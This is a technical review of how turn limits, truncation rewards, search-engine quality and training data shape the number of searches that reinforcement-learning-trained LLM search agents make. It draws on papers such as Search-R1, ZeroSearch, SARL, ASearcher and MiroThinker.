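No published experiment appears to change only the rule for runs that reach a search agent's limit and report how the number of searches changes. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) comes close by training search agents with several different rewards for truncated runs, including an estimate of the unfinished run's value instead of zero. But the program stops these runs to save computing power. Runs that reach the interaction limit receive the environment's ordinary reward, so the comparison doesn't cover them.

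*LexiHorizon* provides indirect evidence, because its reward formula subtracts 0.1 if the final answer lacks the required format and another 0.2 if the model's reasoning block is unfinished. A run cut off before answering can therefore score slightly lower than a wrong answer, depending on the minimum reward the designers set. Correct or partly correct answers earn a bonus that grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30.

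With a context limit of 64,000 tokens, many training runs kept hitting the limit, and then tool use and response length fell sharply. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, tool use rose gradually and levelled off. The fall under the smaller limit looks more like a breakdown of training than the agent learning to search less to avoid the limit. An agent that had learned this should have finished more of its runs, but this one gave a valid answer in only 67 percent of test runs, against 99.9 percent for the agent trained with the larger limit. Its training reward and the variety of its outputs also dropped almost to zero.

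The same paper also tests restarting long runs. Once the model has written 32,768 tokens without answering, the program discards everything except the instructions and the question and lets the model start again, up to three times. The discarded text is not used to update the model. When tested without resets, the agent trained with them produced fewer extremely long responses than the agent trained without them, so training with resets had changed the model's own behaviour. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points on one benchmark, fell by 2.3 on another and stayed the same on a third.

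Discarding long attempts had the opposite effect here from filtering them in the mathematics experiments, probably because the reset also lowers the maximum length of an attempt that can earn a reward. Without the reset, a search could continue past 32,768 written tokens and succeed, and training would then make such long searches more likely. The comparison therefore changes both the length limit and the rule for handling long attempts. It also measures the length of the model's text, not the number of searches.

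Forced answers are harder to assess. When the model reaches 20 turns or 32,768 tokens, Zhu and colleagues have it write its report from the evidence collected so far, but they describe this as a rule for evaluation. In training, the outcome reward is zero if the program can't extract a non-empty report, so unless the program also forces reports during training, the agent is trained under a harsher rule than it is tested under.

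A forced report can still score fairly well because graders give partial credit for each requirement it meets, whereas a forced answer to a question with one short correct answer gets no partial credit. With only eight research turns allowed, the agent's reports scored 67.7 out of 100 on the validation questions, compared with 70.6 under the usual limits.

Giving cut-off runs a reward of zero could have helped shorten this agent's rollouts during training, but it was probably not the main cause. Zhu and colleagues trained a second agent with the same outcome reward and the same rule for missing reports, but without credit for individual turns. In their analysis of the validation questions, the second agent made 668 page visits, compared with 365 for the original agent.

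### Whether the agent knows the limit

Some agents receive no warning that a limit is approaching. Zhang and colleagues' system prompt tells the model to answer once it has gathered enough information and is confident, but does not mention the 30-call limit. Zhu and colleagues' research prompt limits the number of queries in each call but does not say how many turns are allowed.

A model that isn't told its limit can learn about it only through rewards. Because its earlier turns are in its context, it could learn to answer after about as many searches as the training limit usually allowed. If evaluators later raise the limit without telling the model, it has no signal that it can search more.

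In *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a model selects passages from a long text, and the prompt states that it may add up to seven pieces of evidence, drop up to three and link up to four. If the model exceeds a limit, the program ignores the extra action and the run continues, so going over wastes effort but doesn't by itself prevent the model from answering.

A search agent that sees how many turns remain could learn to keep searching while it has plenty and to answer when few are left. Its search count would then depend on both the number in the prompt and the actual cap. Researchers comparing such an agent under low and high limits would need to vary the two separately, for instance by raising the cap from 20 turns to 100 while the prompt still gives the limit as 20.

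## Search counts in training runs under one fixed limit

If every limit stays the same throughout a training run, a change in the number of searches must come from the model, the search engine or the questions, although the cap may hide part of the change. In such runs, reinforcement learning has lowered the number of searches as well as raised it.

### The original Search-R1 curve

Jin and colleagues counted valid searches while training Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model not yet tuned to follow instructions. Training took 500 steps under the default cap of four actions (three searches and an answer). The count rose during training, and they concluded that the model learns to call the search engine more often.

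Rollout length fell sharply during the first 100 steps while the reward rose slightly. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model dropping filler words and adapting to the task. Length and reward then both rose considerably. The researchers attribute the longer rollouts to more frequent searching, since each search adds retrieved text.

Searching grew even though neither the prompt nor the outcome reward explicitly required it. Jin and colleagues deliberately wrote a prompt that sets out the format, so that they could observe what the model learned without being urged to search or check its work.

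Part of the rise may still come from the model learning to write a valid query. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested how much the format matters by adding a small reward for following it. With PPO, the reward raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter base model from 30.3 to 38.9 percent, but that of the 7-billion-parameter model behind the Search-R1 curve only from 43.1 to 43.4 percent. The larger model had apparently learned the format without the reward, so format errors probably explain more of the early part of its curve than of its final level.

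Jin, Yoon and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size. It struggled to make search calls early in training, which they attribute mainly to its difficulty with the required format. Because few runs contained a working search, few could earn a reward for one. With PPO the model slowly learned to search, but with GRPO its training collapsed. A low search count in such a case means that the model never learned to search, rather than that it learned to stop early.

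The training questions also limited how much searching could help. They came from Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough, and HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine facts from different documents, usually two. A model that searched exactly as often as these questions require would average between one and two searches. The cap of three leaves room for an extra check like the one in the fragrance example, but a model that had learned to check once would look much the same as one that would continue for twenty turns if allowed. Distinguishing them requires higher caps, such as those in the later retraining experiments.

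### Turns that fall before they rise

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the real search engine with a second language model that wrote imitation search results. This made training cheaper and let them control how useful the results were. When they trained LLaMA-3.2-3B-Base this way, the number of turns dropped sharply, then rose sharply and levelled off.

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the model quickly learning how to call the search engine, after taking redundant turns when it did not yet know the format. They say the later rise came when the model could retrieve relevant documents and earn higher rewards by using them.

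The early drop doesn't necessarily conflict with the rise in Search-R1, because the two papers count different things. Suppose a model makes three malformed calls and one valid search before training, then no malformed calls and two valid searches after some training. Its turns fall from four to two, while its valid searches double.

The limits may have been constant in ZeroSearch, but the search results were not. Sun and colleagues gradually raised the probability that the imitation engine would return useless documents. At step *i* of *m*, this probability was

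$$p_i = p_s + \frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

where *p<sub>s</sub>* and *p<sub>e</sub>* are its values at the start and the end. For the LLaMA model they were 0.25 and 0.5. By the formula, the probability is still only 0.33 halfway through training, so two thirds of the increase comes in the second half. If worse results had been the main reason for the extra turns, the count should have climbed fastest near the end, but it levelled off.

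That argument is weaker if a turn cap caused the plateau. Sun and colleagues don't state a cap, and their prompt sets no limit on searches, but Search-R1 had a cap even though its prompt set no limit either. Sun and colleagues also trained agents with the probability of useless documents fixed at 0.5 and compared their accuracy with that of the main agents. A plot of turns from those runs would show whether the count also rises when the quality of results stays constant.

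The search counts were probably small. Sun and colleagues estimate the cost of a Qwen2.5-7B run with 64 questions per batch, five rollouts per question and 200 steps, which makes 64,000 rollouts. They put the number of search requests at about 64,000, or one per rollout. Because the totals match so closely, they may have assumed one search per rollout instead of counting the searches. Still, the estimate suggests that a "sharp" rise in turns could mean an increase of one or two.

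### One model with four search engines

Jin, Yoon and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that search counts can rise or fall under the same settings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with PPO four times, changing only the search engine. One engine returned random Wikipedia passages. Another used BM25, an older method that matches the exact words of a query. The other two used E5, which compares the meaning of the query with that of each passage. One of these ran a faster approximate search, and the other ran a slower exact search. Each search returned three passages of about 200 tokens.

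The table gives the results, with recall (a measure of how often the engine finds relevant text) and accuracy averaged over seven question sets.

| Search engine | Recall | Accuracy after training | Searching during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0% | 24.1% | Soon stops |
| BM25 | 17.6% | 35.2% | Gradually increases |
| E5, approximate | 26.1% | 37.9% | Moderate |
| E5, exact | 30.4% | 43.0% | Moderate |

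When searches return random passages, searching doesn't make a correct answer more likely, so an outcome reward doesn't reinforce it. The resulting agent was 24.1 percent accurate, close to the 27.6 percent that Jin and colleagues obtained in the Search-R1 experiments by training the same base model without a search engine. With BM25, searching helps but often takes several attempts, and Jin, Yoon and colleagues interpret the additional calls as compensation for poor search results. Training with E5 was steadier, and the agent found the information it needed with fewer calls.

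Irrelevant text may discourage a model from searching even when the search engine is good. In the original Search-R1 experiments, accuracy fell from 43.1 to 40.0 percent when each search returned five passages instead of three. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra passages contained more noise, which may have taught the model to rely less on retrieved text.

The engine study follows the Search-R1 set-up and lists no turn cap, so its cap was presumably also four actions. Jin, Yoon and colleagues plot the number of calls without discussing exact values, but they print two sets of example runs. In one set, the question is which member of the Hells Angels stabbed a concertgoer in 1969. The agent trained with random passages answers "Manson" without searching. The BM25 agent searches three times and also gets the name wrong, while the E5 agent finds the right man with one search. On a question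 about the French film *Delicatessen*, the three agents search zero, three and two times respectively.

If the default cap applied, the BM25 agent reached it in both examples, and its search count might have kept rising under a higher cap. The curves would then understate how differently the agents had learned to search. Two examples are too few to show how often the agent reached the cap.

Some of the BM25 agent's extra searches were unproductive. In the Hells Angels example, its second and third queries are almost identical, and both return the same page about the Rolling Stones. A weak search engine can therefore raise the search count partly through repetition, even when the agent has a good reason to try again.

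A gradual rise under a constant engine and cap suggests learning, but it doesn't show whether the BM25 agent learned to search more in general or to retry when results look poor. Giving it a better engine after training would help distinguish the two, because a general habit would persist while retries would become less frequent. Jin, Yoon and colleagues swapped engines after training, and the BM25 agent's accuracy on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, rose from 28.0 percent with BM25 to 42.4 percent with exact E5 and 49.6 percent with Google. They report accuracy for these tests, but distinguishing the two habits would require the number of searches.

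The amount of training data also affects whether a model learns to search. Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on sets of one to 10,000 questions. With one question it didn't learn to search, and with ten its training was unstable. With 100 or 1,000 it learned to search steadily. The smallest sets also produced the highest rewards during training, which they attribute to overfitting. A model that trains on a single question can memorise the answer, and then searching adds nothing to its reward.

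### Agents with 32 turns available

A cap of four could hide a tendency to search at length, so training with a much higher cap is a useful comparison. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, trained several kinds of search agent with a maximum of 32 turns. All were trained on the same 45,000 questions, a third each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASearcher-style data, the last of which require longer chains of searches.

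Two of the methods have the model comment on its results as it searches, either by restating the useful information (AutoRefine) or by judging what it has found (ReSeek). The number of different queries declined for both methods during training. AutoRefine fell to an average of less than one search turn per question, despite a limit of 32 turns, so it must have answered some questions without searching. A high turn limit alone therefore doesn't make a model search, even when many of the training questions require it.

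Lee and colleagues, however, describe AutoRefine's training as a collapse, so it had not simply learned to search economically. ReSeek's validation scores also dropped towards zero late in training. Lee and colleagues blame the comments that both methods add to the context at every turn, which fill long runs with the model's own text. If they are right, a generous turn cap may have contributed to the failure by allowing runs too long for the models to handle. A similar collapse occurred in *LexiHorizon* when the context limit was 64,000 tokens.

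Lee and colleagues' own method, SARL, moves the review outside the search. After the model answers, it examines its run in a separate context and judges whether the work is complete. If it finds a gap, the program feeds the review back and the model continues searching. Agents trained this way averaged more than six different queries by the end of training, and the increase was larger on harder questions.

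SARL's reward goes beyond the final answer. In a run with *n* reviews, it is

$$R = r_{\text{final}} \cdot 0.8^{\,n-1} + 0.5\, r_{\text{assess}}$$

The first term shrinks with each review after the first, so the model does better to search thoroughly before it answers. In the second term, *r*<sub>assess</sub> is 1 if the answer is correct after the review, −0.1 if it was wrong and stays wrong, and −2 if the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

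Lee and colleagues tested these incentives by training a version with reviews but without the penalty for repeating them or the reward for useful ones. Its accuracy peaked midway through training and then dropped sharply. Late in training, the version with the full method made more than twice as many different searches. Both versions could use 32 turns and both reviewed their answers, so the difference in searches must come from what the model learned from the rewards or from the failure of the weaker version.

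The turn cap probably didn't limit SARL much. If a model had a constant chance of stopping at each turn and averaged six turns, the capped-count formula predicts that fewer than 1 percent of its runs would be cut off at 32. SARL's average of six queries excludes repeats, so the agent may have used more turns, and a minority of very long runs could still have reached the cap. But the average is far enough below the cap to suggest that the model stopped on its own in most runs.

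In an example from the same paper, a Search-R1 agent looking for a Catholic university treats the University of Pennsylvania as one and answers too soon. The SARL agent works out what it still has to establish and identifies Villanova University. A few more turns would not have helped the Search-R1 agent, because it had accepted a false premise and did not check it.

### Searches after the evidence has appeared

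A rising search count is most useful if the extra searches find missing evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, examined whether they do. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the Search-R1 method and compared checkpoints from before training and after 300, 600 and 900 steps. Each checkpoint attempted 100 questions from each of seven sets, with five attempts per question, for up to 3,500 rollouts. Every attempt had the same limit of five tool turns.

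In each rollout, Liu and colleagues found the first search whose results contained the correct answer, and classed any later search as potentially redundant. Before training, these later searches made up 26.8 percent of the text that the model wrote in rollouts where it both retrieved the correct answer and gave it. During training, the share dipped to 26.4 percent and ended at 32.9 percent.

These figures are shares of text, not counts of searches. If the rest of its text stayed the same length, the model wrote about 34 percent more text for redundant searches. The share would rise by the same amount if the text for redundant searches stayed the same length and the rest became 25 percent shorter. Some shortening is plausible because the original Search-R1 model dropped filler words early in its training.

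"Redundant" is also a rough label. The test checks for the answer's exact wording in the search results, but a passage can contain those words before the agent can know they are the answer. On a two-step question, a passage about the wrong person might name the right city, and the agent would still need the next search. Malformed calls also count as redundant, as would the third search in the fragrance example, even if it was a sensible check.

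GRPO gives every token in a correct rollout the same credit, so it could train a model to search redundantly even if the extra searches brought no benefit. Liu and colleagues found that 33 to 40 percent of the tokens with positive credit belonged either to redundant searches or to correct rollouts that had never retrieved the answer. Useful searches often received negative credit. Of the text that the model wrote in searches up to the first one that retrieved the answer, 38 to 51 percent was in rollouts that ended in a wrong answer.

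This can make an agent search less effectively even as its answers improve. For a group of *n* rollouts with rewards of 1 or 0, Liu and colleagues show that the advantages of all rollouts that retrieved the answer add up to

$$\sum_{\text{retrieved}} A_i = \frac{n\,p_H(1-p_H)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

Here *p<sub>H</sub>* is the share of rollouts that retrieved the answer, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and Δ is the accuracy of those rollouts minus that of the others. On balance, training favours finding the evidence only if Δ is positive.

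Suppose three of five rollouts retrieve the answer and two of those three use it correctly. If one of the other two guesses correctly, the three rollouts with evidence have a total advantage of +0.41. If both of the others answer correctly from memory, the total is −1. The update then penalizes the rollouts with evidence on net, because those without it were correct more often.

Results on two of the question sets fit this explanation. On Bamboogle, the share of rollouts that retrieved the answer fell from 35.2 to 19.2 percent during training, and the share of correct answers supported by retrieved evidence fell from 84.0 to 42.9 percent. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, the share of correct answers supported by retrieved evidence fell from 88.3 to 71.8 percent. Accuracy rose on both sets. Over all seven sets, exact-match accuracy rose from 14.0 to 37.4 percent, while the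 share of rollouts that retrieved the answer rose only from 43.0 to 45.8 percent.

Liu and colleagues trained an agent to search more effectively within the same five-turn cap. They adjusted the credit for each part of a rollout by at most 10 percent, giving more to searches that found the answer and less to redundant ones. With the same search engine, the share of rollouts that retrieved the answer rose to 64.7 percent and accuracy rose to 43.1 percent. They also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, but that change alone did not improve the ordinary Search-R1 agent. The five-turn cap was therefore not the main reason the ordinary agent so often missed the evidence.

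Rewarding retrieval more crudely doesn't seem to work as well. Jin, Yoon and colleagues gave a bonus to rollouts that retrieved the answer but then answered incorrectly. Average accuracy changed little in two of their four comparisons, and with PPO it fell from 43.4 to 41.9 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 38.9 to 34.0 percent for the smaller one. They conclude that the model already learns to write effective queries from the outcome reward, but this is hard to reconcile with the falling retrieval rates on Bamboogle and MuSiQue.

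The checkpoint study suggests that Search-R1 training more reliably teaches an agent to search again before answering than to search until the evidence is complete. How a higher turn cap would affect this habit depends on what makes the agent stop searching. An agent that has learned to make one final check would add one search whether the cap was five turns or a hundred. An agent that keeps searching until something stops it would add dozens under the higher cap, and many of them could be useless. If both agents find the evidence in their second search, a five-turn cap leaves only three more turns in which their behavior could differ.

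## Training runs with very high limits: ASearcher and MiroThinker

In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe ASearcher, a project in which they trained agents under caps of 32 and 128 turns. With caps this high, an agent that makes one final check would run far fewer searches than one that keeps searching until stopped. They argue that low caps are an obstacle because an agent can't discover the strategies that complex questions require if every attempt ends within ten turns.

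The ASearcher paper illustrates the argument with a hard GAIA question. The agent has to identify a bacterium whose genus name refers to Copenhagen, follow a citation on its Wikipedia page to a 2021 article, find papers by two named people, and compare the animals mentioned in these sources. Search-R1-32B, a larger relative of the agents described earlier, had been trained with a cap of about four turns. It never broke the question into parts, and it drew conclusions that its search results did not support. The ASearcher agent worked through one page at a time, concluded that the answer was mice, and used further turns to check it.

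Gao and colleagues also tried Search-o1 with QwQ-32B, the reasoning model from which the ASearcher agent was trained. QwQ-32B had no specific training as an agent. It made many tool calls and found the species, the article and the papers, but it overlooked the key information and reached a wrong conclusion. QwQ-32B could therefore already search at length in a suitable framework, and in this example the trained agent's advantage was in reading and checking.

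The scores on GAIA as a whole also make it hard to attribute Search-R1's lower performance to the cap. Search-R1-32B scored 28.6 percent, Search-o1 with QwQ-32B scored 48.1, and the first version of the ASearcher agent scored 52.8. Search-o1, which had no search training, therefore accounts for about four fifths of the gap between Search-R1 and ASearcher. Search-R1 had also trained on easier questions and without a page reader.

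### Making long runs affordable

High caps can leave hardware idle in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the program finishes a whole batch of rollouts before it updates the model and so has to wait for the slowest one. During ASearcher's training, the longest rollouts made dozens more tool calls than the shortest and generated up to a hundred times as much text. If every turn takes the same time and each rollout has its own share of the hardware, a batch with an average of 27 turns and a longest rollout of 128 keeps the hardware busy only about a fifth of the time. Some systems generate the next batch while the model trains on the current one, but they still wait for the slowest rollout in each batch.

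Gao and colleagues removed the wait by letting each rollout proceed independently and starting an update as soon as enough rollouts had finished. A very long rollout continues during the update, so its later turns may come from a newer version of the model than its earlier ones. *REDSearcher* (2026), another recipe for training search agents, also uses asynchronous rollouts, because its agent interacts so extensively with its environment that synchronous rollouts would slow training considerably.

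Asynchronous training makes a high cap practical but doesn't reward searching. It could slightly distort the start of a training curve, because short runs finish first. The first few batches therefore contain too few long runs, and the average run length would climb for a while even if the model never changed. This effect should disappear once the first long runs have finished, so it's unlikely to explain growth over hundreds of updates.

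### Six searches in one case, over a hundred calls in another

ASearcher capped its agents built on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters at 32 turns, and its agent built on QwQ-32B at 128. When the smaller agents trained with a local copy of Wikipedia, their searches per question rose to about six. Search-R1's default cap allows only three searches, so this growth needed a higher cap, but not one as high as 32. Very few runs would have reached that limit, as with SARL, which had the same cap and a similar average.

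Something else, probably their questions, their abilities or both, kept the smaller agents near 6 searches. The 7-billion-parameter agent never learned to open web pages properly. Gao and colleagues suspect it was too small to learn to summarise long pages reliably. The 14-billion-parameter agent learned to open pages properly late in training, so it made more tool calls in total than searches.

ASearcher's reward multiplied a format score by F1, which gives partial credit. In the small-agent experiment described earlier, searching fell sharply with F1 under a token cap. Searching rose in ASearcher, so partial credit doesn't always reduce it. This fits the hypothesis that the token cap was partly responsible for the earlier fall.

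The 32-billion-parameter agent searched far more than the smaller ones, but the cap was only one of several differences between them.

| | 7B and 14B agents | 32B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5 base models | QwQ-32B, a reasoning model |
| Turn cap | 32 | 128 |
| History the model sees | Everything so far, without cuts | Last 25,000 characters |
| Reward | F1 multiplied by a format score | Verdict of a judge model |
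| Training questions | One set of 35,000 | Another set of 35,000 |

In an early version of the paper, Gao and colleagues reported that the large agent's tool calls reached a maximum of around 40 at training step 200, with peaks of up to 70. In the October 2025 revision, they reported runs with more than 100 calls. The text generated in the longest runs grew from over 150,000 tokens to over 400,000. These figures are all maxima, and a typical run was much shorter.

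This agent's batch size of 64 gives a rough idea of how much shorter the average run was than the longest. If the batch was 64 runs and the longest made about 40 calls, the average would be about 9 calls, assuming a constant chance of stopping after each call. If the batch was 64 questions with several runs each, the average would be lower still.

The early figures are still good evidence of learning. If no run had made more than 70 calls by step 200, the cap of 128 had not cut any run short, and a cap of 80 would have produced the same curve up to that point. Unless another setting changed, the early growth can't have come from a rising limit.

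Trimming the agent's history also made long runs possible. After each turn, the program discards the model's detailed reasoning and keeps a summary of its thoughts along with its tool calls. The model receives only the most recent 25,000 characters of this history at each turn, which keeps its input below 10,000 tokens however long the run becomes. If all the generated text stayed in the context, a run of 400,000 tokens would need more than three times the space in a 128,000-token window.

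But the agent can no longer see its early searches. If each turn adds 1,000 characters to the history, the agent sees only its last 25 turns, so at turn 100 it could repeat a search from turn 10 without any sign that it had already tried it. Some of the calls in the longest runs may be repeats that an agent with a complete history would have avoided.

### Questions that require more calls

Gao and colleagues also made the training questions harder, which can raise the search count even if the agent's habits stay the same. They began with 304,000 questions from HotpotQA and a similar collection, 2WikiMultiHopQA. After training a first model on these questions, they had it attempt each one 16 times. They discarded questions that it never answered correctly, answered correctly at least half the time, or could answer with no more than one search turn. About 16,000 questions were left.

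They then built an agent to write new questions by complicating old ones. One starts as "When was Michael P. Hein born?" The agent first replaces his name with a description of him as the County Executive of Ulster County, New York, who allowed the Catskill Mountain Railroad to keep running between two towns. It then blurs a detail by changing the railroad's name to "a historic mountain railway". A search agent must now identify the official before it can look up his date of birth. The program discards questions that QwQ-32B can answer without tools and those with more than one valid answer. The final set contains 25,624 questions, with an average of 4.27 added facts and 2.10 blurred details each.

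*Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later conference paper on the same project, attributes the agent's long searches to two techniques, this question-writing process and the cap of 128 actions. Training on the questions had two stages. The first used questions of all difficulties, including some that needed only one or two calls. The second used only those that took at least five calls.

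Removing the easy questions immediately raises the average number of calls. If an agent makes 2 calls on half of the questions and 20 on the other half, it averages 11. Dropping the easy half raises its average to 20, although the agent hasn't changed. A training curve that spans both stages therefore reflects both learning and the change in questions. The same applies to comparisons between the agents described in the early and revised versions of *Beyond Ten Turns*, because the second stage took place between the two versions' agents.

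### Training the second stage under a cap of 10

*Beyond Ten Turns* argues against low caps mainly from the behaviour of other teams' agents. According to a summary on the website PaperNotes, the conference paper, *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, contains a more direct test. The summary describes four runs that each continue training for 200 steps from the checkpoint at the end of the first stage. One keeps the full method, one lowers the turn cap to 10, and two keep the cap at 128 but use other questions. Of these two, one uses the first-stage questions and the other uses questions from AFM, another project on training search agents.

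| Turn cap | Training questions | Average calls in training | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Second stage | 26.59 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| 10 | Second stage | 3.48 | 49.2% | 39.3% |
| 128 | First stage | 5.40 | 51.6% | 43.0% |
| 128 | AFM | 4.12 | 50.9% | 39.9% |

xBench-DeepSearch is a set of 100 difficult questions in Chinese. The second row assumes that the run with the lower cap used the same questions as the full method, which the summary implies but doesn't state outright.

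The low cap cut some runs short, but it also led the agent to stop earlier on its own. If an agent that averages 26.59 calls under a cap of 128 had the same chance of stopping at every turn, it would still average around 8 calls with a cutoff at 10 turns. The agent trained under the cap of 10 averaged only 3.48, and by the same rough calculation, the cap stopped about one in twenty of its runs. Most of the difference between 26.59 and 3.48 must therefore come from when the agents stopped on their own.

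The agent with the low cap made fewer than five calls on average, even though the second-stage questions were supposed to need at least five. Training may have taught it to give its best guess early. On a question that needs 15 calls, no rollout under a cap of 10 can collect all the evidence, so success depends on guessing or a lucky shortcut. The program drops groups in which every rollout fails, so the remaining training signal comes mostly from questions the agent can answer quickly.

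A high cap alone didn't lead to much more searching either. Under a cap of 128, the agents trained on first-stage or AFM questions averaged 5.40 and 4.12 calls, not far above the agent with the cap of 10. Some of the difference in call counts between agents is due to easier questions, because the table counts calls on whatever questions each agent was training on. All four agents also attempted the same two benchmarks, where the full method scored highest, but the table reports only their accuracy there. Call counts on those benchmarks would show more clearly how the agents' learned habits differ.

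Lowering the cap removes 23.1 of the 26.59 calls, and going back to the first-stage questions removes 21.2. Long searches occurred only with both the higher cap and the later questions, so the two reductions add up to far more than the total, and the growth can't be divided into a percentage from each.

The experiment did not test an agent trained under a low cap from the start. All four agents had already completed the first stage, apparently with a cap of 128, so the second agent had a higher cap early in training than later. This makes its low count more striking, because it must have kept few, if any, of the longer searches the first stage allowed.

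ASearcher's most quoted number, "exceeding 100 turns", is about what one would expect from the longest runs of an agent that averages between 20 and 30 calls. If the natural mean is about 27 calls and the chance of stopping is constant, roughly 2 percent of runs would make more than 100 calls. The same summary puts the model's average before training at 1.67 calls, so the growth in the average is still very large, though part of it reflects the harder questions.

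Accuracy gains depended less on long searches than the growth in calls did. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 15.0 points on GAIA and 22.4 points on xBench, which implies starting accuracies of 43.7 and 28.7 percent. The agent whose second stage had a cap of 10 averaged fewer than four calls in training, but it scored 5.5 and 10.6 points above those starting levels, more than a third of the GAIA gain and almost half of the xBench gain. These proportions are approximate because the GAIA set has only 103 questions and the xBench set has 100.

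Work by another group also suggests that the training questions matter. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained Qwen3-8B on ASearcher's synthetic data, using fixed collections of documents instead of the live web. The resulting agent reliably makes more than ten searches, and they describe the multi-turn dataset as critical. Their model is only slightly larger than the ASearcher agent that reached about 6 searches, so small size alone doesn't prevent an agent from searching more. However, Qwen3 is newer than Qwen2.5 and may have been a better starting point.

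Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could produce this behaviour without supervised fine-tuning. Starting with demonstrations can help, but in their experience it tends to fix the model in a pattern of searching many times, even when the question is simple. A high search count can therefore come from imitation rather than from learning when more evidence is worth looking for.

### Forcing a minimum number of turns

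Gao and colleagues also tested the finished 32-billion-parameter agent by forcing it to keep using its tools for a minimum number of turns. As they raised the minimum, its average accuracy rose across GAIA, xBench-DeepSearch and Frames, a set of questions that require information from several sources. They conclude that complex tasks need long runs, and that training therefore needs a large turn limit.

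The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, at least for some questions in these sets. If an agent would have stopped after 5 turns with a wrong answer, and a 20-turn minimum leads it to find the mistake, the extra searching was useful. But the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider its first answer, and a prompt to check its work might do the same with fewer calls.

The second half doesn't follow, because the test involves no training. The same minimum number of turns might also raise the accuracy of an agent trained under a cap of 10, or of the untrained QwQ-32B. Testing both alongside the agent trained under a high cap would show whether that training makes the additional turns more useful.

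The result also suggests that the trained agent stops too early, since forcing it to continue improves its accuracy. Even after training with a limit of 128 turns, the agent seems to have learned only some of the persistence that helps on these questions. An outcome reward may be too weak a signal to teach the rest, because each extra search only occasionally changes the final answer.

An agent can also search more by running several times on the same question. Gao and colleagues ran the finished agent 16 times on each question and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, combine the conclusions. This scored 71.8 percent on GAIA, compared with 58.7 for a single run of the agent alone. Some of the gain may come from DeepSeek-V3, since using it just to summarise web pages raised the score to 60.3. A count of calls per run would miss this kind of growth, because no single run had to be longer.

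### MiroThinker's 600 tool calls

*MiroThinker* (2025) treats the depth of an agent's interaction with its tools as a third thing to scale, alongside model size and context length. The MiroMind team built and released the agent in versions with 8, 30 and 72 billion parameters. They report that it can make "up to 600 tool calls" per task with a context window of 256,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 100 for previous open-source models. ASearcher's longest runs had already passed 100 calls by its October revision.

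Reaching 600 calls depends on the rule for dropping old tool results, under which the program keeps all of the model's thoughts and actions but only the most recent results. With the figures used earlier for a smaller window (300 tokens written and 2,100 returned per turn, with five results kept), a 256,000-token window holds about 107 turns without the rule and about 818 with it. Without the rule, 600 turns would fit only if the model's text and the tool output together averaged less than about 430 tokens per turn. The MiroMind team found that the rule didn't reduce performance, and their explanation is that the model's next action depends mostly on recent results.

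The figure of 600 is the most tool calls MiroThinker can make, not the number it makes in a typical run, so it can't be compared with ASearcher's average of 26.59 as a measure of persistence. Comparing it with ASearcher's longest runs is also imprecise, because MiroThinker's tools do more than search and open pages. The agent can also create a sandboxed computer, run commands and Python code in it, and transfer files. A task that involves a calculation could therefore add several calls without any additional searching.

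Its page-reading tool affects the count in the other direction. The agent specifies the information it needs from a page, and a smaller language model extracts it. One call can replace several turns of reading through a long document. It also returns less text, which leaves more room for later calls.

Reinforcement learning was the last of three training stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate complete runs by other models, including GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1. Some of these runs were produced by several agents working together. The second stage, preference optimisation, was meant to align the model's decisions with the goal of each task. If the imitated runs contained long searches, the model could already have been searching at length before reinforcement learning began, as Wu and colleagues' experience with fine-tuning suggests.

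The MiroMind team credit reinforcement learning with making this kind of scaling efficient, and report that performance improves predictably as the agent interacts more with its environment. When a designer changes how many calls an agent makes on the same questions, this trend is evidence that the calls help. The trend is harder to interpret across agents or training stages, because a better-trained agent may both search more and read more carefully.

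### Fewer turns and fresh starts

The same team later gave much less weight to the number of turns. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), they write that longer runs alone do not reliably improve performance, and that inaccurate steps can make long runs worse by adding noise and carrying errors forward. They now aim for "effective interaction", and report that MiroThinker-1.7 performs substantially better than version 1.5 while taking fewer turns on complex tasks.

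They attribute this to an additional training stage that teaches planning, reasoning, tool use and summarising as separate skills. If each search is more likely to find something useful, the agent needs fewer of them. A falling search count would then be a sign of progress, although a rising count could also be one for an agent that used to stop after one search. MiroThinker-H1, a second system in the same paper, puts extra effort into verification by evaluating intermediate steps, then auditing the whole run and comparing possible solutions before answering.

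MiroThinker-1.7 still keeps only the last five tool results. When a run reaches the turn cap without a valid answer, the program discards everything except the question and restarts the agent. After a set number of restarts, it makes the agent answer with whatever it has. These restarts complicate any comparison of turn counts. The team also chose the turn cap separately for each benchmark, so differences in average turns between benchmarks could come partly from the caps.

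A log of the last attempt alone would greatly understate the work on a question that needed restarts. Suppose the agent has a constant chance *p* of stopping after each turn and the program allows *R* restarts under a cap of *C* turns. The expected total over all attempts is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{C(R+1)}}{p}$$

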